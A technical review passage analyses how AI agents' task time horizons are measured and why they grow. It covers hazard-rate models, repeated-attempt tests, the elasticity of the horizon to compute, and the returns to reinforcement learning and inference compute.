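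Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that every METR-style curve with $\beta$ of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. In one of his simulations, the hazard was constant within every task, yet the fitted Weibull shape $k$ was 0.53. The data are even compatible with a hazard that rises during each task, if the tasks differ enough. So the estimates that changed Ord's mind cannot show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Finding $k$ below 1 for every model doesn't strengthen the case, because all the models faced the same mixture of tasks.

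Tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty. On about two-thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If every such task had a 50% chance of success, eight attempts would all end the same way less than 1% of the time. Hilton's account fits better because a task's hardest subtask stays the same from one attempt to the next. But if the AI model's numbers are drawn afresh for each attempt, the chance that all eight end the same way is 22%, still well below the observed two-thirds. Over the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had the same outcome throughout, compared with about 60% expected from independent attempts under the shared-slope curve.

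The time a task takes humans also doesn't consistently track its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian estimated difficulty separately from length and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas a steady risk of failure per minute would make a 30-minute task as risky as fifteen 2-minute tasks. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

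Researchers dispute how much this variation lowers the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes the horizon for tasks of average difficulty for their length from the horizon for tasks picked at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimates 21 minutes for the first and 0.8 minutes for the second, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss originally argued that METR had measured the first kind of horizon and so overstated reliability about tenfold. METR's Thomas Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already averages over easy and hard tasks of each length, and Moss conceded that he had mischaracterised the curve.

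Barry's own analysis also used the random-task definition but gave 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspects that Moss treated errors in researchers' guesses of task length as real differences in difficulty. This seems likely to explain at least part of the gap, and 0.8 minutes is probably far too low.

### What repeated attempts reveal

Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish a mixture from a hazard that really falls. Under a constant hazard, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task with the same hazard. At any given success rate, the task length at which two attempts both succeed should therefore be half the length for a single attempt. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so requiring two successes should shorten the length by more than half, and by less than half if the hazard rises.

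Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no AI model for which the hazard clearly fell. For the five strongest models on the older suite, requiring two successes moved the curve by only 0.24 to 0.43 of a doubling, rather than the full doubling that a constant hazard predicts. The 95% intervals were all below one doubling, which suggests a rising hazard. These estimates use attempts made at different times to guard against temporary faults that affect several runs at once.

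The newer data are less clear. Only five of the ten strongest models could be tested in this way, and three had intervals below one. In a related analysis limited to tasks with measured human times, none of the ten did. The test also assumes that difficulty varies equally among short and long tasks. If difficulty grows faster than human time, the hazard would appear to rise even if no run became riskier as it proceeded. Zhao acknowledges that the data can't distinguish this from a hazard that really rises. AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding for his preprint, so an independent replication would be useful, but the conclusion that the success curve alone cannot show a falling hazard follows from simple mathematics.

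### Recovery from errors

Better recovery from mistakes, to which Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the growth in horizons, lowers the rate of fatal errors. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and repairs a share $r$ of its errors. The chance of a fatal error is then $\varepsilon(1-r)$ per step, and the 50% horizon is about

$$H_{0.5} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon(1-r)}$$

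With a 2% error rate and half of the errors repaired, the horizon is 69 steps. Raising the repaired share from 50% to 75% doubles the horizon, as halving the error rate would. Doing both quadruples it. A test that scores single steps measures only $\varepsilon$, so it would not detect the doubling that comes from repairing more errors.

Recovery makes the hazard fall during a task only if it gets better as the work proceeds, for example because the agent has written tests that catch later mistakes. If the agent repairs the same share of errors throughout, the hazard is lower but still constant. Self-conditioning pushes the hazard up as the work proceeds. So does a limit on tokens or time, because each repair uses up some of what remains.

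Hilton points out that the constant-hazard account ignores recovery from small errors, while the hardest-subtask account ignores failures on easier subtasks. The two accounts could describe different agents. An agent that never notices its mistakes fails like a chain, because each extra step adds risk, whereas one that catches nearly all of them fails mainly on subtasks it cannot do, so the hardest subtask matters most.

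### Consequences for forecasts

Forecasts of highly reliable work depend strongly on the choice of curve. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon reaches today's 50% horizon after about six doublings, or three and a half years at seven months each. With a Weibull curve and $k=0.6$, it takes ten doublings, or six years. Ord puts the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the estimate from METR's logistic curve. If the two curves have the same 50% horizon and the same steepness there, the Weibull estimate at $k=0.6$ is closer to one fifth of the logistic one, so the factor depends on the fit. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fit slightly better overall, while Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible in advance, but neither reason is much of a basis for a forecast at 99%.

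The shape also affects how much the horizon grows when errors fall. On a short task, the Weibull failure rate is approximately $0.69\,(t/h)^k$, so if $k$ stays fixed, the horizon is proportional to the short-task failure rate raised to the power $-1/k$. Halving that failure rate doubles the horizon when $k$ is 1, multiplies it by 2.2 when $k$ is 0.9 and by 3.2 when $k$ is 0.6. If developers halved failures on short tasks every year, the horizon would double every 12 months with a $k$ of 1 and about every 7 months with a $k$ of 0.6. A $k$ of 0.6 would also shorten the loss-based estimate of the doubling time from 19 to 22 months to between 11 and 13 months, which is still slower than METR observed.

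These multipliers apply to the failure rate over a whole pool of short tasks. If the curve is shallow because the pool mixes easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, then halving every task's hazard only doubles the horizon. When $k$ is 0.6, it also reduces failures on the short tasks by only about a third, because many of those failures are on tasks the agent would probably still fail. Developers would have to cut every hazard by a factor of 3.2 to halve the failures, so the larger gain in horizon comes with a correspondingly larger reduction in hazard.

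Repeated attempts give a more direct estimate of how the horizon depends on the hazard. Doubling the hazard throughout a task squares the chance of success, making it equal to the chance that two independent attempts at the original hazard both succeed. Quadrupling the hazard makes it equal to the chance that four such attempts all succeed. Zhao cites a reanalysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, in which the 50% horizon for succeeding on all four attempts was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one attempt. It would be four times shorter if every task had the same constant hazard. If the relation also holds when the hazard falls, halving the hazard on every task would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only about 1.5.

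However, successive AI models don't improve by the same factor on every task. Cutting the error rate by any constant factor doesn't help with a task that an agent has no chance of completing, and many tasks near the horizon on METR's suite are roughly like this. A new model that learns to do some of these tasks can extend the horizon considerably even if it makes careless mistakes as often as before.

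## The measured relation between training compute and task horizon

Researchers can also relate the task horizon to training compute without counting steps or measuring error rates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. The scaling laws for loss imply roughly 90 times as much, so at least one link in the argument from loss to task length must be wrong or incomplete.

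### How two steady trends imply a power law

Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

Here $Y$ is the 50% horizon, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is a multiplier for better algorithms, and $F$ can be any smooth function. Anything that lengthens the horizon without adding training compute, such as longer reasoning, has to count as part of $A$.

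Let $g_Y$, $g_C$ and $g_A$ be the growth rates of these quantities, measured as the yearly change in their natural logarithms. A 1% rise in either $C$ or $A$ raises effective compute by 1%, which raises the horizon by $\gamma$ percent, where $\gamma$ is the elasticity. Therefore

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

This follows from the first equation alone, and $\gamma$ could still change from year to year.

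The next assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, $E$, which developers use to try out research ideas:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\phi}E^{\lambda}$$

A higher $\lambda$ means extra compute speeds up research more, and a higher $\phi$ means improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that $g_A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\phi}$. If experimental compute grows steadily, $g_A$ settles at the rate that keeps this fraction constant, which is $(\lambda/\phi)\,g_E$. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at recent growth rates, half of the adjustment to this rate takes only months.

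If developers also keep dividing their research and development compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, $C$ and $E$ both grow at the rate of the total, $g_R$. Then

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\right)g_R$$

Between 2019 and 2025, task horizon and training compute both grew at roughly constant rates. With $\lambda$ and $\phi$ fixed, $\gamma$ must have been constant too. A function with a constant elasticity is a power law, so $Y$ is proportional to $(AC)^{\gamma}$.

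Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's total research and development compute from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them. The task horizon of OpenAI's models grew at nearly the same rate as the company's compute, doubling about once for each doubling of compute.

Algorithms were improving at the same time, so this doesn't mean the elasticity $\gamma$ is 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.454, a developer that doubled its training compute and changed nothing else would lengthen the horizon by only 37%. The rest of the doubling in horizon would have to come from better algorithms, which requires $\lambda/\phi$ to be about 1.2. Whitfill and colleagues cite an outside estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, which is reasonably close, although it comes from a model in which research staff are a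 second input.

Assuming that experimental compute is the only input to research rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems doing research speed up progress while compute stays fixed. Adding human staff to the model makes less difference. In a rough calculation by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute while staff numbers grow as before would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

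The trends over time are weak evidence for the power law. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, even if neither affects the other. For example, if inference compute also grew exponentially, the horizon would appear to follow a power law in inference compute too.

### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

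Model families provide a better test, because a developer usually trains all the sizes in a family with the same methods. If the horizon is a power law in effective compute, the log of the horizon should rise linearly with the log of training compute within each family, and the slope should be the same across families trained with different algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 because they judged that, within each family, data quality differed little between model sizes and there was little distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs).

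The researchers inferred most of the horizons in this test from benchmark scores, using a method that Kwa had developed at METR. They ran the Llama models directly on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally would, and they advise giving those results less weight.

They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, allowing a different starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. This slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the same models appear several times, so they provide much less evidence than 30 independent points would. The direct measurements cover a much narrower range. The Llama models have between 8 and 405 billion parameters and the same training data, so their compute differs by a factor of only about 50.

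The horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta didn't give larger models more data. Frontier developers have probably increased data and parameters together. To adjust for this difference, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to predict each model's loss, then calculated the least compute that could have achieved it. With this adjusted compute, the shared slope explained 94.9% of the variation. The elasticity of 0.454 comes from this second fit.

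A curve whose elasticity falls as compute grows fits even better than the straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.972 against 0.949. An extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat, though, and two families are too few to show whether the elasticity really falls. If it fell from 0.454 to 0.3 at the frontier, doubling the horizon would take ten times as much effective compute instead of 4.6 times. Whitfill and colleagues make projections with both a constant and a falling elasticity, and describe the evidence for a constant one as consistent with their theory but not decisive.

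Even a perfectly straight line would support only the theory's claim that the elasticity is constant for a given algorithm. It would not show that algorithmic progress follows experimental compute, because algorithms do not improve within either family.

### Checking the elasticity against the trend over time

If the elasticity is $\gamma$, doubling the horizon takes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times as much effective compute, or about 4.6 times as much when $\gamma$ is 0.454. At that value, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

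If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve 3.5-fold each year, effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year. The task horizon then grows by a factor of $17.5^{0.454}$, or about 3.7, a year, so it doubles every 6.4 months. This is close to the seven months that METR originally reported.

However, the figure of 3.5 comes from the same equation. Whitfill and colleagues rearranged it to

$$g_A = \frac{g_Y}{\gamma} - g_C$$

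and put in their elasticity along with the measured growth of horizons and compute. Using the result to calculate the growth of the horizon simply reverses this step. An elasticity of 0.3 would have given algorithmic growth of about 15-fold a year and the same doubling time, so the match doesn't tell us whether 0.454 is right. The estimate of algorithmic growth is also very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

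A more informative check takes its estimates of algorithmic growth from studies that didn't use METR's horizons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several. The table shows the doubling time each would imply at an elasticity of 0.454, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Implied doubling time of the horizon |
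|---|---|---|
| Gains that don't depend on model scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 11.5 months |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 7.3 months |
| Compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science | 3.2-fold | 6.9 months |
| Solved from METR's horizons by Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |

The second row best matches the $A$ in the theory, although it covers only the first stage of training. Its 95% interval gives doubling times of 5.5 to 8.8 months, so the elasticity passes this test for METR's older trend. The test is loose, since an elasticity of 0.4 or 0.55 would also pass.

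The first row points to a possible problem with the theory itself. In that study, nearly all of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. If most algorithmic progress works this way, $A$ depends partly on $C$ and isn't a separate multiplier. Some of the growth that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to algorithms would then disappear if training compute stopped growing. Newer algorithms could also have a higher elasticity than those behind Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

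The more recent horizon trend is much harder to match. METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. At an elasticity of 0.454, matching that trend would require algorithms to improve almost 16-fold a year, and matching a doubling time of 3.6 months would require about 36-fold. Neither rate is plausible as a gain in training efficiency alone. If algorithms had improved 2.7-fold a year, as in the second row, the 131-day trend would need an elasticity of about 0.77.

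Tadepalli estimates that software, meaning everything except training compute, accounts for 46% of the horizon's growth, with a range of 31% to 71%. This baseline combines the 131-day trend with a rate of algorithmic growth that Whitfill and colleagues calculated from an older, slower horizon trend. Solving the equation again for the 131-day trend gives a share of about 65%, which is still within his range.

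### Estimates through a capability index

A second way to relate training compute to task horizon uses an index that combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a capability score for each of 179 models from their results on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or training compute. It assumes that a model's result on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

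Using about 60% of the models for which METR had measured horizons, they then fitted

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,S - 4.58}$$

where $S$ is the capability score. On the remaining models, the formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-4 has a score of 1.60, which converts to just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5 has a score of 2.65, which converts to about 3 hours. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 points. Frontier models gained 0.55 points a year, so their horizons should have doubled roughly every four months.

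Fogelson and colleagues note that this index correlates strongly with the logarithm of training compute. If the index is linear in log compute and the log horizon is linear in the index, the horizon is again a power law in compute.

A breakdown that Tadepalli reports gives a rough estimate of the elasticity. Compute accounts for 0.27 points of the yearly gain and software for 0.30. A gain of 0.27 points multiplies the horizon by 2.7. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the elasticity is about 0.66, and doubling the horizon takes only 2.8 times as much effective compute. The same breakdown implies that algorithms improved about 5.3-fold a year.

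An elasticity of 0.66 fits the recent trend better than 0.454 does, but it combines several uncertain estimates from different samples. It also isn't fully independent of the Llama and Qwen result, because both use benchmark scores to estimate horizons. Still, the two estimates are much closer to each other than to the 90-fold figure.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a 2026 post by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, relates horizons to a similar index that Anthropic calculates with additional internal benchmarks. The consultant read the index values off a chart and fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizon, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The line predicted 50% horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's task suite could not measure a horizon as long as the second at the time, but the predicted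 80% horizons of 2.6 and 5.5 hours were within its range.

Such close fits are weaker evidence about task length than they seem. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian estimated an ability score for each AI model from its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. The match was closer than that between METR's horizons and the ones Nguyen and Fithian calculated from their own curve, which fit the data better. METR's horizon may therefore behave largely like a general ability score expressed in minutes, so another general ability score would be expected to predict it.

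Task difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability can lengthen a model's horizon a lot in that range. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, when the best horizons were still under an hour. An elasticity estimated on models from that period may overstate how much the same increase in compute would lengthen a horizon of several hours.

### Why 4.6 times and not 90

Under the loss laws, using 90 times as much compute with the same algorithms halves the reducible loss, which should double the horizon. With an elasticity of 0.454, the same increase makes the horizon 7.7 times as long.

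An error in the Chinchilla exponents cannot explain this difference. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for compute-optimal training, they converted each model's predicted loss into compute with the same formula that gives the 90-fold figure. Their fit therefore relates the horizon to predicted loss, with the horizon growing 7.7-fold each time the reducible loss halves. Different exponents would change how much compute each halving takes, but the horizon would still grow 7.7-fold per halving.

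The inferred horizons are a more serious concern. Converting benchmark scores to horizons could exaggerate the differences between small and large models, and the high $R^2$ wouldn't rule this out, because a slope that is too steep can still fit well. Ho and colleagues found that individual benchmarks vary in how well they predict METR's horizons. Among the 18 with enough data, the median $R^2$ was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, predicted horizons worse than guessing the average. But the conversion would have to make the slope almost three times too steep to account for the whole gap. The slope from the direct Llama measurements was fairly similar to the others, which makes such a large error less likely.

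Distillation would bias the result in the other direction by making the family's slope too shallow, because a small model trained on a larger one's outputs performs better than its own training compute would suggest. Correcting for that would raise the elasticity and widen the gap. Better data or more careful later training for the larger models would make the slope too steep, but this probably explains only a little if the sizes had similar training.

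A large part of the gap may therefore come from treating a step of a task as if it were an average token. For example, 95% of the reducible loss might come from word choice and fall with an exponent of 0.14, while the other 5% comes from decisions that can make a task fail and falls with an exponent of 0.45. The exponent for the total would be the weighted average, about 0.155, as in the original Chinchilla fit. It would be hard to tell from the total loss that the errors that matter were falling three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Serval's finding that a fourfold increase in parameters cut one kind of error at least ninefold shows that individual kinds of error can fall this quickly.

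Recovery from mistakes could have a similar effect. If the chance of making a mistake and the chance of failing to repair it both fall with an exponent of 0.155, the rate of fatal errors falls with an exponent of 0.31, and doubling the horizon takes about 9 times as much compute instead of 90. If a mistake is fatal only when an independent check also misses it, and the check's failure rate falls with the same exponent of 0.155, the combined exponent is 0.465, very close to the measured 0.454. This match shows that the explanation is possible, but nobody has measured how the repair rate changes with training compute.

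The horizon may also depend on how strong a model is, and not just on how often it makes errors. In Hilton's account, the horizon measures a model's strength against the hardest part of a task, much as a chess rating measures strength against an opponent. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of Hex, Connect Four and other games in which players' ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Those ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so strength grew as a power law in compute. If horizons grow in the same way, their exponent depends on how quickly larger models learn to do harder subtasks, and there is no particular reason for it to match the exponent for predicting text.

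## Task data, reinforcement learning and inference compute as inputs

Total training compute is a poor guide to some of the largest recent improvements. DeepSeek gave its reasoning model R1-Zero 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts at only 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. At an elasticity of 0.454, that much extra training compute would lengthen the task horizon by 1.7%. Training models to reason has improved them far more than this, so compute must improve models much more in some uses than in others. Total training compute also doesn't reflect which subjects the training data covered, or how much compute the finished model uses on each task.

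### Relevant data and the subtasks a model can do

Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, explains the growth of time horizons through task data. He treats the time a person needs for a task as a rough count of its subtasks, each of which requires the agent to know or work out something. The subtasks in a field such as software engineering come from a large common pool, and longer tasks contain more of them.

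The hazard rate in this theory is the share of the pool that the agent can't yet do. It replaces the per-step error in the compounding formula, but here the agent fails because it lacks a skill or piece of knowledge.

For horizons to grow exponentially over time, this share has to shrink exponentially. Sourbut's best guess, which he says is uncertain, is that the share depends on how much relevant evidence the agent has about how to do each subtask. Developers have increased their training data roughly exponentially. If the share falls as a power law in the amount of relevant data $D$, with exponent $\alpha$, the horizon is proportional to $D^{\alpha}$ and so grows exponentially too.

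Sourbut infers the power law from the two exponential trends without deriving it, but a simple argument gives one. Suppose the $i$-th most common kind of subtask has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{1+a}$, and a model can do any kind that appears a few times in its data. With $D$ examples, it learns roughly the $D^{1/(1+a)}$ most common kinds. The remaining kinds have a combined frequency proportional to $D^{-a/(1+a)}$. The exponent $\alpha$ is then $a/(1+a)$, which is always below one, so doubling the horizon takes more than twice as much relevant data. With $a=1$, it takes four times as much.

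The theory implies that horizons grow separately in each domain. Sourbut expects that large amounts of automated practice in software and mathematics won't transfer much to medical discovery or robotic manipulation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tasks in other domains one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding without improving everything else. Both models are fairly small, and transfer might be better in larger ones.

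If agents failed only on subtasks they can't do, repeated attempts at the same task would always have the same outcome. In METR's data, the outcome was the same across all attempts in 83% of sets, so the theory fits many failures but not all. Sourbut allows for borderline subtasks, which an agent sometimes completes, and suspects that these are where longer reasoning helps.

The theory's main weakness is that nobody has measured relevant data independently of results. A token of web text is not equivalent to a token from a successful programming session, and reinforcement learning has made the total number of tokens even less informative. If researchers counted data as relevant only when it improved performance, no result could contradict the theory.

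### Removing the most common errors

Developers' priorities could also produce exponential growth. An error that occurs once in 100 hours of work hardly matters while an agent makes another kind of error every hour, so developers fix the common errors before the rare ones.

A simple model of this process ranks the types of error by frequency and assumes that each type is $r$ times as common as the one before, with $r$ below one. Each new AI model eliminates the $n$ most common types that remain. Each release therefore multiplies the total frequency of errors by $r^n$ and the horizon by $r^{-n}$. If $r$ is 0.9 and $n$ is 7, the horizon slightly more than doubles with each release. If releases are evenly spaced, the horizon grows exponentially in calendar time.

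The horizon grows faster if developers release models more often, fix more types of error in each release, or find fixes that work for many types at once. Reinforcement learning may have increased $n$, the number of types fixed per release, because it offers a systematic way to fix any failure that a program can detect. If $n$ rises permanently from 7 to 14, the growth rate doubles. If developers fix 14 types in one release and then go back to 7, the horizon is about twice as long as it would have been but grows at the old rate.

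The result depends heavily on the assumption about rare errors. If the combined frequency of the remaining errors is inversely proportional to the number of types already fixed, fixing seven more types per release makes the horizon grow only linearly. Starting from seven fixed types, the horizon would be 11 times as long after ten releases, compared with about 1,600 times under the first assumption. To keep growth exponential, developers would have to fix exponentially more types with each release, much as they need exponentially more data in Sourbut's theory. Nobody seems to have measured which assumption better fits AI agents.

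### Returns to reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues conducted the largest published study of how results improve with reinforcement-learning compute, using over 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to results up to 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

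The curves flatten as compute grows. Rearranging the formula shows that well beyond $C_{\text{mid}}$, the distance to the ceiling falls as $C^{-B}$. Khatri and colleagues estimated $B$ at about 2 for their best recipe, so doubling the compute cuts the remaining distance to about a quarter. Further gains therefore soon become small. The ceiling for the 8-billion-parameter model was about 61%, so about 39% of attempts would still fail however long the run continued.

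Developers can raise the ceiling by changing something other than the length of the run. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly but reached a higher level. A larger model outperformed a smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. In an earlier version of the recipe, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Each change gives a one-time gain, so continued growth requires developers to keep finding new ones.

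It is hard to tell early in a run whether a curve is about to flatten. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to their Qwen runs, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they extended training to nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely, while the run that also included code levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

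Reinforcement learning may also work mainly by making a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, models often solved more mathematics problems on a single attempt after training, but fewer within 1,024 attempts. BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, was an exception. Training raised success on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

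Greater consistency lengthens the horizon only on tasks the model can already do occasionally. Both studies also used short problems with checkable answers, and Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks to future research, so neither study gives an elasticity of the task horizon.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates the returns to reinforcement learning and inference compute from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At this rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% with reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much of it.

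We can translate this very roughly into task length. Raising the success rate from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by 16. If the odds on METR's tasks rose by the same factor, and METR's slope $\beta$ were 1, the horizon would be 16 times as long, which is four doublings. Each doubling would then take 10 times as much reinforcement learning or about 3 times as much inference compute. Ord estimates that o3 had about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and METR's horizon estimates somewhat more than doubled, from about 40 minutes for o1 to 110 for o3. But o3 may have differed from o1 in other ways, and competition problems are a poor substitute for long programming tasks.

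The poor returns from reinforcement learning hardly mattered while it was a small part of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that spending on the two was already equal for its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning could not provide gains at little extra cost for much longer. His evidence for how performance improves with reinforcement learning compute is limited, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its o1 chart and published training curves for only one kind of test.

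### What a long attempt teaches

In pre-training, a model learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, it gets at most one bit of information from a whole attempt. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that reinforcement learning makes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information available per hour of training than pre-training does. The upper figure applies to long tasks, where an attempt can take over a million tokens.

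An attempt gives a full bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely. At a 10% success rate it gives 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08. In both Khatri et al. and Cheng et al., the model attempted each problem 16 times in a training step. The model learns from the differences in reward between these attempts, so if all 16 fail, it learns nothing from that problem.

Under a constant hazard, this makes tasks far beyond the current horizon almost useless for training. A task four times as long as the 50% horizon has a 6% success rate, so 16 attempts have a 64% chance of including at least one success. For a task eight times as long as the horizon, that chance is only 6%. The model must therefore get better at moderately long tasks before much longer ones become useful for training.

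Each attempt also takes more compute as the horizon grows. If developers train on tasks near the 50% horizon and tokens rise in proportion to task length, doubling the horizon doubles the compute per attempt. Even if the number of attempts needed stayed constant, the elasticity of the horizon to reinforcement-learning compute would be 1. If that number also doubled, the elasticity would be 0.5. Rewards for partial progress and skills that carry over from shorter tasks would reduce the compute needed.

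However, counting bits probably overstates the inefficiency. Much of what a model learns from ordinary text is about wording, while one bit about whether a program works is directly relevant to the skill developers want to improve.

### Returns to inference compute

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to make more attempts. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a program can recognise a correct answer, 10 independent attempts succeed about 10% of the time, 100 attempts 63% and 1,000 attempts almost always. The success rate plotted against the logarithm of compute is an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle. Forethought points out that one therefore can't tell from OpenAI's o1 chart how much better o1's reasoning is than brute force.

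How much retrying lengthens the horizon depends on when the agent discovers its mistakes. If the hazard is constant and the agent can check only the finished task, 10 attempts make its 50% horizon 3.9 times as long, and 100 attempts make it 7.2 times as long. In this case, the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

Checking every step is much more effective. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, notices every mistake and gets one retry, it fails a step only if the retry also fails. If the first and second mistakes are independent, the failure rate per step falls to 0.01% and the horizon rises from 69 steps to about 6,900. The retries add only about 1% to the work, though the checks also take compute. In practice, agents miss many of their mistakes, and an agent that doesn't know how to do a step will usually fail at it again.

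Measured horizons eventually stop growing as the token budget increases. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that model's horizon exceeded two hours at its largest budget. The older GPT-4o levelled off at around 10 minutes, and no practical number of extra tokens would have brought it up to GPT-5's horizon.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the author expects that doubling a model's inference spending doubles the length of the tasks it can do, just as paying a person for twice as many hours does, but only up to a point, after which each extra dollar adds less. The author guesses that in domains where work is easy to check, eight times the inference compute might double the horizon. The post's charts use invented data, so this pattern is a hypothesis.

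### How much of the recent gain came from longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an earlier version of Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. He fitted a line to the reasoning model's scores at different output lengths and used it to estimate the model's score with as few tokens as the earlier model used. The difference between that estimate and the earlier model's score is the gain at equal length. The rest of the improvement came from reasoning up to 30 times as long.

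| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, percentage points | Gain from longer reasoning, percentage points | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice mathematics competition | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to longer reasoning. They compared the old model with the new one with its thinking turned off. Even with thinking off, the new model wrote about twice as much as the old one, so the comparison credited training with some of the benefit of longer output.

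Ord's figures are good evidence that the first reasoning models needed long outputs to do well. They don't show that the old model would have done equally well if it had written more, because, as Ord emphasises, reinforcement learning taught the new model to use the extra length. The figures also cover only one pair of models on short questions, and he notes that comparing successive reasoning models would be more informative.

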